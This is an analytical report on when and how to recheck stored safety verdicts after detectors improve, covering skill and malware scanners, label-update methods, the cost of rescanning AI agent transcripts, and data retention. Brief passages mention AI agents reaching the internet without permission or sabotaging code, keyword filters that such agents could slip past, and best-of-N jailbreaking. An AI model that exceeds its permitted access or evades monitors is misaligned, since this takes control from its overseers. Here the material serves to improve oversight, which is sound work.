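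Adding a new kind of detector can also change far more verdicts than updating an old one. In June 2026, ClawHub introduced SkillSpector, an NVIDIA tool that looks for risks such as hidden instructions and excessive permissions. SkillSpector flagged 49 percent of the skills, compared with 8 percent for VirusTotal. If ClawHub had treated every SkillSpector flag as a "malicious" verdict, it would have blocked almost half of its listings. Instead, it shows the findings as advice and leaves the verdict to its own review system, ClawScan.

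### Conditions for routine rescanning

Routine rescanning is practical only if each check takes little computing, as comparing a message with a new signature or looking up a hash does. ClawScan uses an OpenAI model to assess the evidence on each skill, and in June 2026 it used millions of tokens a day to review a few thousand newly published versions. Running it daily on all of the roughly 67,000 skills would multiply its token use.

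Staff time can limit rescanning more than computing time does. *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a nightly SkillSpector scan at the company Workloft, which covers 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files in about five minutes. The first scan produced 276 serious findings, and someone had to read them all. None was malicious, and 269 were false alarms. Workloft now sends alerts only for findings that nobody has reviewed, so staff do not have to read the same false alarms every morning. It also keeps the scanner at one version to guard against tampering. Until Workloft updates that version, the nightly scan can detect changes in the skills but cannot benefit from improvements in the scanner.

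The system must also be able to reach the item. ZAP cannot remove messages from mailboxes on a company's own servers. ClawHub can block further downloads of a skill, but that does not remove copies already on users' computers. Unit 42 describes earlier malicious skills that scheduled tasks on the computer, so the attacker kept access even after the user removed the skill. In November 2026, OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* told publishers what to do if they were emailed about a malicious version, but described no similar warning for people who had installed it.

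Finally, the action should be easy to undo, because a new verdict can be wrong too. An administrator can release a message that ZAP has quarantined. If a customer's policy is to delete messages in a category, ZAP takes no action on them, which avoids permanent loss. *Detect messages with spam or malware using Zero-hour auto purge*, an older Microsoft guide, also describes ZAP moving wrongly flagged messages from the junk folder back to the inbox. In its current guide, Microsoft tells customers to report such mistakes to the company.

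Other consequences are harder to reverse. ClawHub has automatically banned publishers when VirusTotal identified their skills as known malware. Antivirus engines often flag a file one day and clear it the next, so a ban based on a single rescan could punish a publisher for a brief false positive. Blocking downloads of the skill while the registry rescans it would protect users and be much easier to undo.

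## Which old verdicts should be rechecked, and when should the new one win?

Rerunning a better detector on every stored item is expensive, and some of the new answers will be wrong where the old ones were right. For image labels, researchers have found that a good compromise is to rerun only the most uncertain items and weigh the old and new answers together. In one test, this kept four-fifths of the accuracy gain with a tenth of the reruns and about a fiftieth of the new mistakes. It works much less well when harmful items are rare, as they usually are in safety work. In that case, the best rule depends on how much worse a missed harmful item is than a false alarm, and on how many disagreements people have time to review.

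### What each choice gains and loses

Suppose a service stores verdicts on a million items, of which 1,000 are harmful. The old detector caught 70 percent of the harmful items and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the harmless ones. The new one catches 90 percent and wrongly flags 0.5 percent. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so the new detector is no more likely to miss an item because the old one missed it.

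The new detector catches 270 of the 300 harmful items that the old one missed, but misses 70 of the 700 that the old one caught (negative flips). Among the harmless items, it clears 9,940 of the old detector's 9,990 false flags but adds 4,945 new ones.

| Policy | Items rerun | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old verdicts | 0 | 700 | 9,990 |
| Rerun and overwrite everything | 1,000,000 | 900 | 4,995 |
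| Rerun only the cleared items | 989,310 | 970 | 14,935 |
| Rerun only the flagged items | 10,690 | 630 | 50 |

Rerunning only the cleared items catches the most harm, because the service never withdraws a flag, but it increases false flags by half. Rerunning only the flagged items takes very little compute and removes nearly all the false flags, but the service then catches fewer harmful items than it did before it had the better detector.

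### The Prediction Update Problem

Träuble and colleagues call the general version of this choice the Prediction Update Problem. An operator has stored predictions for a large set of items but does not know the true labels. New models arrive over time, and the budget covers reruns on only part of the set. The operator wants to improve accuracy, introduce few new errors and keep spending low.

Their method keeps a probability for every possible label of every item. All labels start out equally likely. Each time a model judges the item, the method applies Bayes' rule:

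new probability of a label ∝ previous probability × how often the model gives this answer when that label is the true one

It then rescales the results to add up to 1. The last factor comes from the model's confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true label. The researchers estimate this table from labelled test data.

In the million-item example, suppose each item's starting probability of being harmful is the true rate of 1 in 1,000. The old detector clears 30 percent of harmful items and 99 percent of harmless ones, so a "safe" verdict lowers that probability to about 0.03 percent. If the new detector then flags the item, the probability rises to 5.2 percent. The operator needs to store only the latest probability for each item, since it already accounts for the earlier verdicts.

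To choose which items to rerun, the method calculates the entropy of each item's label probabilities, −Σ p log p. Entropy is zero when one label is certain and highest when all labels are equally likely. The method reruns items, starting with the highest entropy, until the budget runs out.

Träuble and colleagues tried several rules for replacing a stored label. The simplest stores whichever label is now most probable. A more cautious one, CostRatio, replaces the stored label only if the new label is more probable by a chosen factor. An operator who thinks a negative flip does ten times as much harm as a correction does good would set the factor to ten.

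They tested the method with 17 image classifiers, introduced roughly in order of accuracy as if each were a new release. The stored items were 25,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. The first classifier labelled 56.5 percent of the photographs correctly, and the other 16 served as updates.

| Rule for replacing labels | Photographs rerun per update | Final accuracy | Total negative flips |
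|---|---|---|---|
| Newest label wins | All | 79.2% | 24,214 |
| Majority vote of all models so far | All | 78.9% | 7,352 |
| CostRatio, factor of ten | All | 77.0% | 2,112 |
| Newest label wins | Random 10% | 71.3% | 1,958 |
| Newest label wins | Most uncertain 10% | 76.1% | 2,468 |
| CostRatio, factor of ten | Most uncertain 10% | 75.2% | 515 |

Replacing every photograph's label with the newest one gave the best accuracy, but also caused nearly one negative flip per photograph over the 16 updates. With a 10 percent budget, the choice of photographs to recheck strongly affected accuracy, while the replacement rule mainly affected the number of negative flips.

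A cautious rule gave up more accuracy when the stored photographs differed from the test data. Träuble and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on 18,547 photographs from ObjectNet, which show everyday objects in more varied conditions. Accuracy started at 7.9 percent. With a 10 percent budget, letting the newest label win raised it to 23.7 percent with 996 negative flips, while CostRatio raised it to 17.2 percent with 122. An operator whose stored items differ from the detector's test set may therefore lose much of the improvement by protecting old labels.

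### Rare harm and adaptive attackers

Equal starting probabilities are reasonable for a thousand image categories of similar size, but not for safety verdicts. In the million-item example, they would imply an 88 percent chance that an item is harmful if the old detector flagged it and the new one cleared it. The true figure is 0.7 percent. Träuble and colleagues' method lets operators start from better estimates when they have them, and a safety system needs those estimates.

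Even with the right starting rate, the method would choose the wrong items for someone trying to find missed harm. A flagged item has a 6.5 percent chance of being harmful, and a cleared one about 0.03 percent. The method reruns flagged items first because their chance is closer to 50 percent. A budget of 10,000 reruns would all go to the 10,690 flagged items, and the method would find none of the 300 harmful items the old detector missed.

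A bigger budget would not solve this. When the new detector flags a previously cleared item, the item is still 95 percent likely to be harmless, so the method keeps the "safe" label. This minimises the total number of errors, but it treats a missed virus and a false alarm as equally bad. CostRatio does not fix this, because it weighs negative flips against corrections without distinguishing missed viruses from false alarms.

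The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful, as Träuble and colleagues acknowledge, because developers often train successive models on the same data. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) measured how much the errors of two image classifiers overlapped. The classifiers had the same design and error rates of about 30 percent. Independent errors would have produced negative flips, where the old model is right and the new one is wrong, on 21 percent of the images, but only 6.4 percent were negative flips.

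If the detectors' errors in the example overlapped to the same degree, overwriting everything would lose about 21 harmful items instead of 70 and recover 221 instead of 270. The net gain is 200 either way, because it depends only on the two detection rates. But 79 harmful items would pass both detectors, compared with 30 if their errors were independent. A second "safe" verdict from a similar detector is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

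Attackers also make it unreliable to assume that a model's accuracy on test data holds for the stored items. Joyce and colleagues trained a malware classifier whose area under the precision-recall curve was 0.997 out of 1 on ordinary test files. When they replaced the malware in the test with the 6,315 malicious files that every VirusTotal engine had initially passed, the score fell to 0.572. Part of the fall reflects the smaller share of malware in that test. But the same kind of classifier scored 0.899 on a test with even less malware, drawn from families absent from its training data. So the files that got past the engines were unusually hard for the new classifier too. An operator who estimated its confusion matrix from ordinary files would put too much trust in its "safe" verdicts on files like these.

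### Predicting which verdicts will change

An operator with a small budget would ideally rerun only the items whose verdicts are about to change. In *Measure Twice, Quarantine Once*, Krisiloff, then at the security company FireEye, trained models on past VirusTotal reports to predict these changes. Krisiloff found them "generally predictable", whichever rule a user applied to combine the antivirus engines' answers into one label. VirusTotal caps daily rescans, so the predictions helped decide which files to rescan first. This produced more accurate labels sooner than waiting for the engines to agree.

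A simple rule can avoid many pointless rescans. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015) studied 1.1 million programs that users had sent to VirusTotal. Among those scanned more than once, 29.6 percent gained at least five detections between the first scan and the last, and only 0.25 percent lost that many. The researchers treated four detections as enough to call a program malicious, so they rescanned only programs with fewer than ten, since a program with ten or more was very unlikely to fall below four. This rule is suitable for finding missed malware, but it would not uncover a harmless program that ten engines wrongly flag.

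The same researchers also had to choose which programs a human should review to help train the next version of their detector. A common approach, uncertainty sampling, picks the items closest to the detector's threshold. Miller and colleagues instead took the programs that no engine had flagged and that their own detector did not confidently call malicious, and sent the highest-scoring ones for review. Any they did not send would go into the training data as harmless, so a review changed that data only if it found malware. Their detector then caught a share of malware 17 percentage points higher than with uncertainty sampling.

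An operator rerunning a detector to find missed harm should likewise start with the cleared items that came closest to being flagged, which is possible only if the system saved their scores. But some malware scores low. With 80 reviews a day, the detector caught only 42 percent of the malware that every engine had missed at first. Random checks are a poor way to find the rest, because in the million-item example, 10,000 cleared items chosen at random would include only about three harmful ones.

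Negative flips are harder to predict. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in five updates of small open language models. On a broad multiple-choice test, they found that among questions the old model had answered correctly, low confidence in the new model's answer was a good sign that it was wrong. This sign scored between 0.82 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But an operator without the true labels cannot tell which questions the old model answered correctly, and across all questions the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. For computer code, comparing how probable the old and new models found the same answer often helped, but no single sign worked best for every task and update.

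### Training new detectors to keep old catches

Developers can also reduce negative flips before they release a new model. These flips can occur even when the data and design stay the same. Yan and colleagues compared two classifiers trained on the same images but with different random starting points. Both were 78.3 percent accurate, yet they gave different results on 10.4 percent of the images. Replacing one with the other would therefore cause negative flips on about 5 percent of the images without improving accuracy.

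Their remedy, focal distillation, adds a penalty during training whenever the new model's output differs from the old model's:

penalty = (α + β if the old model was correct) × distance between the two outputs

With the preferred values, α = 1 and β = 5, an example that the old model got right counts six times as much as one it got wrong. Training therefore pushes the new model to copy the old one's correct answers much more strongly than its mistakes. Negative flips fell from 6.4 to 2.4 percent of images, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.3 to 30.5 percent. Copying the old model equally on all examples did worse on both measures, with 3.9 percent negative flips and a 31.1 percent error rate.

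Yan and colleagues did better still by replacing both the old and the new model with a group of 16 models and averaging their outputs. This cut negative flips to 1.7 percent and the error rate to 26 percent, but each prediction took 16 times as much computing. No method helped much when the new model also had to learn 500 extra categories. Focal distillation then reduced negative flips only from 8.1 to 7.1 percent, so developers who add new categories of harm to a detector may also find negative flips hard to prevent.

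Krisiloff tested similar ideas on malware in *Churning Out Machine Learning Models* (2019). Retraining a classifier on newer files raised its accuracy from 99.10 to 99.33 percent but introduced 246 errors that the old version had not made. Adding to the old model instead of rebuilding it cut the new errors to 113, with accuracy at 99.34 percent. Another version, which gave less weight to training examples that the old model had got wrong, also made fewer new errors and was 99.38 percent accurate. Krisiloff suggests that some of those examples were mislabeled, so giving them less weight improved the training data.

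Preserving old catches can also make a detector miss more malware overall. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, updated malware detectors with each new three months of data, without full access to the older files. With one common updating method, 3.4 percent of the malware in a collection called ELSA went from caught to missed in an average update. Focal distillation, a method for preserving old catches, cut this to 1.2 percent, and overall detection fell by less than a percentage point. In a second collection, TESSERACT, it cut the losses from 2.9 to 1.8 percent, but overall detection fell from 85 to 81 percent, although a larger share of the detector's flags were correct.

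Retraining on all the old and new files worked better in both collections. In TESSERACT, it lost only 0.5 percent of the malware per update and detected 92 percent overall. Ghiani and colleagues consider full retraining impractical for antivirus companies, whose collections can grow to billions of files. It may be practical for a smaller detector with a modest archive.

*RAGFlip* describes another later approach, by Schumann and colleagues (2024), who blend the parameters of the old and new models. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) builds on work that limits negative flips during training. It applies a similar limit to a model that can decline to answer, using separate images to check how many correct answers the model would give up. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) addresses a different kind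 of loss, where an attacker can fool the new model on an input for which the old one resisted the attack.

An operator who buys a detector cannot retrain it but can count the negative flips before switching to a new version. *RAGFlip* (2026) does this for search systems, comparing results query by query when an independently trained system replaces the old one. For detectors, the operator would run both versions on items whose true labels are known.

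The labels used in such a test can make a new detector look better than it is. When Miller and colleagues trained their detector only on labels that existed at the time, it caught 72 percent of malware with a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent. When they trained it on labels from scans made months later, the measured detection rate was 91 percent. No operator could achieve this, because the corrected labels would not exist yet. The gap is also another reason to recheck old items, since corrected verdicts can help train the next detector. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, giving the detector the final labels four weeks after each program appeared raised detection from 76 to 80 percent, and doing so after one week raised it to 84 percent. These are upper limits, because real scanners can take longer to recognise malware.

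### Settling disagreements

In the million-item example, the two detectors disagree on 15,225 items after a full rerun. The table shows what each combination of verdicts implies, again assuming independent errors.

| Old verdict | New verdict | Items | Harmful | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | 680 | 630 | 93% |
| Safe | Harmful | 5,215 | 270 | 5.2% |
| Harmful | Safe | 10,010 | 70 | 0.7% |
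| Safe | Safe | 984,095 | 30 | 0.003% |

Letting the newest verdict win is a simple rule, and it is the best automatic one if missing a harmful item is between about 18 and 142 times as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless one. Below 18, the 4,945 new false flags outweigh the 270 extra catches, so the service should flag an item only when both detectors do. Above 142, the 70 lost catches outweigh the 9,940 false flags avoided, so it should keep every flag from either detector. A service might reasonably let the newest verdict win for phishing but keep all flags for ransomware. If harmful items were ten times rarer, both break-even points would be about ten times higher.

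The rule also assumes that the newest verdict will last, which is often untrue of a single antivirus engine.

The break-even points come from weighing both verdicts, the base rate and how serious each kind of error is. Weighing verdicts has a larger advantage over a simple rule when there are more detectors. *Better Malware Ground Truth* (Kantchelian, Tschantz and colleagues, 2015) compared ways of combining antivirus engines on 279,327 programs. With only 100 labelled examples for learning how much weight to give each engine, its model caught 80 percent of malware with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. The best rule that only counted how many engines flagged a program caught 60 percent.

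The weights need updating along with the detectors. Krisiloff gives the example of a system that flags a web address if it scores above 0.9, or above 0.5 if it is also on a blocklist. If a retrained model gives every ".com" address a higher score, the system may flag more of them even though nobody has changed its rules.

Another way to use both models is to return to the old one when the new one seems unreliable. Sheng and Lu tried this on the 10 percent of answers that looked riskiest. In one mathematics test it caught 40 percent of the negative flips, but it also discarded correct new answers. Of the examples they discuss, only a coding test showed a clear overall gain, of 1.8 percentage points, or about three of its 164 problems.

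People can review the items on which the old and new verdicts disagree. *Deployment of Machine Learning Models for Discernment of Threats*, a patent by Rajamani, Song and colleagues, describes a system that analyses a file further when two versions of a model disagree on it. If people reviewed all 15,225 disagreements in the example and made no mistakes, the service would flag 970 harmful items and 50 harmless ones, a much better result than any automatic rule in the example achieves.

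Real reviewers make mistakes. Suppose they recognise 90 percent of harmful items and wrongly flag 5 percent of harmless ones, error rates that Miller and colleagues tested. The service would then flag 936 harmful items and 794 harmless ones, which is still more harmful items and fewer harmless ones than if it always used the newest verdict. Keeping every flag would be better only if missing a harmful item were more than about 400 times as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless one.

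The main obstacle is time, because reviewing all the disagreements would take 190 days at 80 a day. Reviewers should start with the items that only the new detector flagged, which would take 65 days. About one in 19 of these is harmful. They would have to read about 143 of the items that only the old detector flagged to save one correct detection. The service also needs a temporary verdict for each item in the queue, and the break-even points can help it choose one.

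Miller and colleagues provide the best evidence that a few reviews can help a lot. Their detector caught 72 percent of malware without reviews, 77 percent with 10 reviews a day, and 89 percent with 80. That last figure fell to 82 percent if the reviewers made mistakes at the rates above. However, they simulated the reviewers by revealing later scan results, and real analysts may make different mistakes. Their data covered only about 1 percent of VirusTotal's submissions, so reviewing all submissions at the same rate would take about 8,000 reviews a day.

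Reviewing disagreements also cannot find the 30 harmful items that both detectors cleared. These are mixed in with more than 984,000 harmless ones, so a person checking 80 items at random each day would find one about every 410 days. An outside report, such as a security company's warning about a specific file, is much more likely to reveal them.

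## What does rechecking cost, and what has to be kept to make it possible?

A cheap AI model could read 481 million agent transcripts for about $2 million. If a filter first picked out the 2 percent most likely to matter, running the model would cost less than $40,000, and paying people to check its flags would probably cost more than that. Storing the transcripts costs very little by comparison. But the originals are often gone, because AI companies delete many conversations within 30 days to protect their customers' privacy.

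### Computing and storage

AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text that averages a little less than an English word. In 2026 Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs that its agents had reached the internet when they should not have. If those transcripts averaged 20,000 tokens, they would total 9.6 trillion tokens, and reading them at $1 per million tokens would cost $9.6 million.

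Actual input prices differ by a factor of 40. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) puts GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest version of that model, at 20 cents per million tokens. The normal price for Claude Fable 5.2 works out to $8 per million, because Anthropic charges 20 cents per million for text the model rereads from a cache (a temporary store), which is 2.5 percent of the normal price. The same calculation gives $2 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

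| Input price per million tokens | Reading all 481 million | Reading only the 9.2 million that a filter passed |
|---|---|---|
| $0.20 (GPT-5.6 Luna) | $1.9 million | $36,800 |
| $1 (assumed) | $9.6 million | $184,000 |
| $2 (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | $19.2 million | $368,000 |
| $8 (Claude Fable 5.2) | $77 million | $1.5 million |

Luna also charges $1.20 per million output tokens, so a 200-token verdict adds 6 percent to the bill, while 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict would add 60 percent.

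Rescans qualify for discounts that live checks often don't. Anthropic halves its prices for batch jobs, which don't need immediate answers. A monitor also reads the same instructions before every transcript, and those instructions can be cached. Reading 2,000 tokens of instructions 481 million times with Fable 5.2 would cost $7.7 million at the normal price, but about $190,000 if every read came from the cache.

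Storing the text costs far less than reading it. At about four bytes per token, all 481 million transcripts would take up 38 terabytes. At 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storage would cost about $770 a month, less than 0.5% of the cost of a single full reading, even with Luna.

### A cheap first stage

A two-stage scan runs a cheap filter on everything and a more expensive detector only on what the filter passes:

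total cost = number of items × (filter cost per item + share passed × detector cost per item)

Anthropic's filter searched for web addresses and public IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet. It selected 9.2 million transcripts, about one in 52, and Claude read those. Searching for text patterns like these needs no AI model, so it adds little to the cost.

This kind of filter can only find text that matches its patterns. An agent that sabotaged a colleague's code without going online might leave no web address in its transcript, and a log that recorded the agent's commands but not their results might omit the address the agent reached. Web addresses are a reasonable sign of internet access, but someone looking for deception would have to search all 481 million transcripts again with a different filter.

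The second stage cannot recover transcripts that the filter drops. If the filter passes 90 percent of the harmful transcripts and the detector recognises 95 percent of those, the scan finds 85.5 percent of the harmful transcripts. Even a perfect detector would raise that only to 90 percent, so an operator with a better detector may also need a looser filter. Passing 10 percent of all transcripts instead of 2 percent would cost about $192,000 with Luna.

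A scan can also leave gaps if relevant transcripts aren't selected for it. For an earlier, smaller scan, Anthropic used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, but the agent missed a set of runs that had internet access, including one that contained an attack on a real system.

Anthropic's wider scan found the four incidents the company already knew about. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the filter works, because a filter that caught only half of such cases would still catch all four one time in 16. The four incidents also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they may have been unusually alike.

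An operator can test a filter further by checking a random sample of what it dropped. Fable 5.2 could read 100,000 of the dropped transcripts for about $16,000. If it found nothing, and if it recognises harm reliably, the operator could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 are harmful. But with 472 million dropped transcripts, that limit still allows for about 14,000 harmful ones. Lowering it to under 100 would require reading about 14 million dropped transcripts, more than the filter passed.

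A cheap model could also serve as the filter. If Luna read every transcript and passed 2 percent to Fable 5.2, the two stages would cost about $3.4 million, compared with $77 million for Fable 5.2 alone. Luna could detect sabotage that contains no web address, but it would miss anything too subtle for a small model.

### Reviewers, notices and appeals

Suppose the second-stage detector flags one in 1,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts, and a reviewer who costs $50 an hour spends 20 minutes on each flagged transcript. Reviewing the 9,200 flagged transcripts would take about 3,070 hours and cost $153,000, roughly four times as much as having Luna read the 9.2 million. If Luna had read all 481 million and flagged them at the same rate, review would cost $8 million. A filter can therefore save more money on reviewers than on computing.

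Fable 5.2, the most capable model, could also reread all 9,200 flags before reviewers see them, at a cost of about $1,500. If it correctly cleared even a tenth of them, it would save about $15,000 in reviewers' time. It might also clear some real cases, so reviewers should still read a sample of what it clears.

A company that rescans customers' conversations may have to explain its decisions and hear appeals, whereas rescanning its own test transcripts leaves it with no users to notify. OpenAI's responses to violations range from a warning to closing an account. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, the company may notify the user with its reasons, and it reverses the action if an appeal succeeds. If a rescan led to action against 1,000 users and a fifth of them appealed, spending an hour on each appeal would take 200 hours. The amount of work depends on how many people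 the company acts against, so a rescan that only corrects internal records may add almost none.

Business customers can take on some of the work through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic began introducing in fall 2026. A customer can keep the monitored data in its own cloud account and have its own staff review the flags. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the customer's cloud provider charges for storing the data, reading and writing it, and moving it out. Each rescan of the stored data would therefore add to the customer's bill.

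### Rescanning on a schedule

Web pages and other live items change without notice, so operators may recheck them on a schedule. Search engines face the same problem with their copies of web pages. Cho and Garcia-Molina worked out how much of such a collection stays up to date in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*.

They assume that an item changes at random, on average λ times per period. The chance that it has not changed by a time *t* after the last check is e^(−λt). With *f* evenly spaced checks per period, the gap between checks is 1/f, and averaging the chance over that gap gives:

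average share up to date = (f/λ)(1 − e^(−λ/f))

For items that change once a year on average, one check a year keeps 63 percent up to date, four keep 88 percent and twelve keep 96 percent. The first three extra checks add 25 percentage points, while the next eight add less than 8. These figures assume evenly spaced checks. If the operator picks items to check at random, the share up to date is 1/(1 + λ/f), where λ is the average number of changes per year and f is the average number of checks. At one check a year, that is only 50 percent.

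Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that checking every item equally often always keeps more of a collection up to date than checking items in proportion to how often they change. Suppose one page changes nine times a day, another changes once a day, and there is time for one check. By their rough estimate, checking the slower page does nine times as much good, because its copy stays correct for much longer. In their example of five pages that change between one and five times a day, with five checks available each day, the best schedule never checks the fastest-changing page.

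That is poor advice for a safety system, because an attacker could escape rechecking by changing a page constantly. The formula also counts every out-of-date copy as equally bad, but a stale "safe" verdict is much worse on a phishing page than on a news site. Pages that change too fast for scheduled rechecks need a check when someone clicks the link.

Cho and Garcia-Molina tested the assumption of random change by visiting about 720,000 pages on 270 popular sites every day for four months in 1999. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely matched the model. Changes made by attackers may not fit it, since attackers choose when to swap a page. An operator can also recheck a page when there are signs that it has changed, in addition to following a schedule. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) extends the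 crawling model to include such signs, even when they are sometimes wrong.

The formula does not suit a detector upgrade. When items change independently, only some verdicts go out of date at a time, and steady rechecking can keep up. An upgrade puts every old verdict in doubt at once, including those checked the week before with the old detector, even though most will turn out to be unchanged. Suppose an operator with 12 million stored files rechecks a million a month. A new detector would take a year to reach them all, and if another arrived after six months, half the files would never go through the first one. Rescanning an unchanged file with an unchanged detector achieves nothing, so the operator would do better to save most of its rechecking capacity for the weeks after an upgrade and start with the verdicts most likely to change.

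### What each kind of record allows

What an operator can recheck depends on what it kept.

| What the operator kept | What it can do later |
|---|---|
| Label only | Count or undo old decisions, but rerun nothing |
| Score and detector version | Apply a new threshold |
| Original item | Run a new detector, apply a redefined rule or have a person review it |

Scores are less useful if the operator keeps them only for flagged items. Suppose a system flags everything above 0.8 and deletes all lower scores. The operator can later raise the threshold to 0.9 and clear some old flags, but cannot apply a threshold of 0.7 to old items, because the scores between 0.7 and 0.8 are gone.

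In 2024, Anthropic said it kept safety classifiers' scores for seven years "for all products". According to *How long do you store my data?*, it now keeps scores for up to seven years only when they come from flagged chats, and keeps the chats themselves for up to two years. The scores can therefore outlast the chats by five years. During that time, Anthropic can still see that a detector once flagged someone, but nobody can run a better detector on the chat or read it to settle an appeal.

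Developers who use OpenAI's free moderation service have to keep their own records of the content they submit and the scores they receive. OpenAI stores neither as part of its abuse monitoring, so a developer who saves only the label cannot recover them from OpenAI.

### How long Anthropic and OpenAI keep conversations

Anthropic and OpenAI treat saved chats differently from API traffic, the requests that customers' own software sends to a model. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* give the usual retention periods. Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the company does not normally store their prompts or the model's responses.

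| Traffic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Saved consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Ordinary API traffic | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days, including detector scores |
| Flagged traffic | Up to 2 years, with scores up to 7 years | No fixed limit for API traffic if law or protection from harm requires longer |
| API traffic with zero retention | Not stored, but flagged content may stay up to 2 years | Not stored, except images flagged as possible child sexual abuse |

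Under zero retention, Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to keep only what its detectors flag or the law requires. A better detector could later overturn some of those flags, but it could not find harm that the first detector missed, because that traffic was not kept.

Anthropic has made an exception for its most capable models. Since June 2026 it has required customers to accept 30 days of storage for these "Covered Models", though it has temporarily exempted some eligible customers.

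Thirty days is still short compared with the time between new models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Fable 5 as added on June 9, Fable 5.1 on August 31 and Fable 5.2 on November 9, which leaves gaps of 83 and 70 days. If a safety team used each new model to recheck old traffic, only conversations from the last 30 days would still be stored. With steady traffic, that is 36 percent of the conversations from the first gap and 43 percent from the second.

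Some records last longer. If a consumer lets Anthropic train on their chats, the company may keep de-identified copies for up to five years. Running a new detector on these copies could help estimate how much harm the old one missed, but tracing a hit back to an account would be hard. For business customers, Anthropic by default keeps transcripts of agent sessions that run on employees' computers, in products such as Claude Code, for six years. An employer with access to these transcripts could rerun a monitor on years of agents' work.

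### Privacy and safety

Anthropic says it introduced the 30-day rule because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt until one gets past the model's safeguards. Each failed attempt may look harmless alone. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also spread across sessions and accounts, and the use of a stolen password is hard to spot without a record of how the customer normally behaves.

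This is a strong argument for keeping conversations for a few weeks, but it does not by itself justify keeping them until a better detector arrives, which could take months. The case for keeping them that long depends on how much serious harm a later detector would find and whether anyone could still act on it.

Storing conversations also creates a risk that a thief could steal them, an employee could misuse them or a court could demand them. A court can even prevent a company from keeping its promise to delete data on time. In OpenAI's legal dispute with the New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would normally have deleted.

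Banks, hospitals and law firms also object because they may have to notify all their clients and rewrite contracts before another company can hold client data. Strict rules also govern who may read privileged legal documents or unpublished financial information. Anthropic limits who can read the data it keeps and logs each access in a way that reviewers cannot alter. These measures reduce the risk of snooping, but they do not help a law firm that has promised not to let anyone else hold its clients' files.

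Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns of misuse across related conversations. Despite the name "zero retention," a copy still exists on servers that the customer controls. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that automated systems check the content and send OpenAI only a limited signal about the type of risk. The customer sees the full alert and can share the content to appeal.

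Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works in a similar way, so the two companies are now closer than their original policies suggest. Storing the data with the customer largely resolves the objection to giving it to an AI company. It also gives the customer more control over re-evaluation, since the AI company cannot run a newer detector on data the customer has deleted. A customer whose own employees are misusing the model might have reason to delete the data early.

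An operator could also keep a small part of its traffic for longer. If it normally deletes everything after 30 days but keeps the 1 percent of cleared conversations that scored closest to the threshold for a year, it would store only about 11 percent more. Those are the conversations whose verdicts a better detector would be most likely to change. But the operator would miss harmful conversations that had scored low, and it would be keeping private conversations for a year even though most of them were harmless.

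## Should an old verdict be overwritten, left alone or kept beside the new one?

Turnitin, whose software checks students' work for signs of AI writing, leaves its old verdicts alone when it improves the detector. Wikipedia's edit-scoring tool, ORES, ignored scores from earlier versions and had a script for deleting them. Google's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity, did not show users which version had produced a score, so researchers unknowingly compared old scores with new ones. A safer design stores each new verdict beside the old one, with its date, detector version and threshold. This takes few resources and lets an auditor find out both which verdict the system gave on a given day and what later turned out to be true.

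### Turnitin's fixed reports

Turnitin updated its detector in October 2025 and February 2026 to catch more AI-written text, and improved its Spanish-language detector in May 2026. According to its release notes, *AI writing detection model*, none of the three updates changed existing reports, and anyone who wants a score from the new version has to resubmit the paper.

Leaving an old verdict alone protects people who have already relied on it. Suppose a university opens a misconduct case in September over an essay that Turnitin scored as 60 percent AI-written. If an update in October changed that score to 25 or 90 percent, the panel would be judging the student on a different score from the one the student had answered.

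The rule also leaves known mistakes in place. In August 2023 Turnitin fixed a bug that occasionally highlighted bibliography references as AI writing, and told users to resubmit affected papers. If a teacher had not read the release notes, the student's faulty report would have remained.

Different detectors can score a student's draft and final version. The University of Bristol warned staff in its *Turnitin AI writing reports update* that scores might change between drafts submitted before October 14 and final versions submitted after it. Turnitin applied the update automatically, and the reports looked the same as before. A lecturer who saw a draft at 0 percent and a final version at 40 percent might conclude that the student had used a chatbot after the draft. The same problem affects classmates who submit the same assignment on October 13 and October 15.

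In an earlier notice, *Turnitin AI detection update*, the University of Bristol told staff to resubmit papers whose reports were generated before August 27, 2025 if they wanted Turnitin to check for "humanisers", tools that rework AI text to avoid detection.

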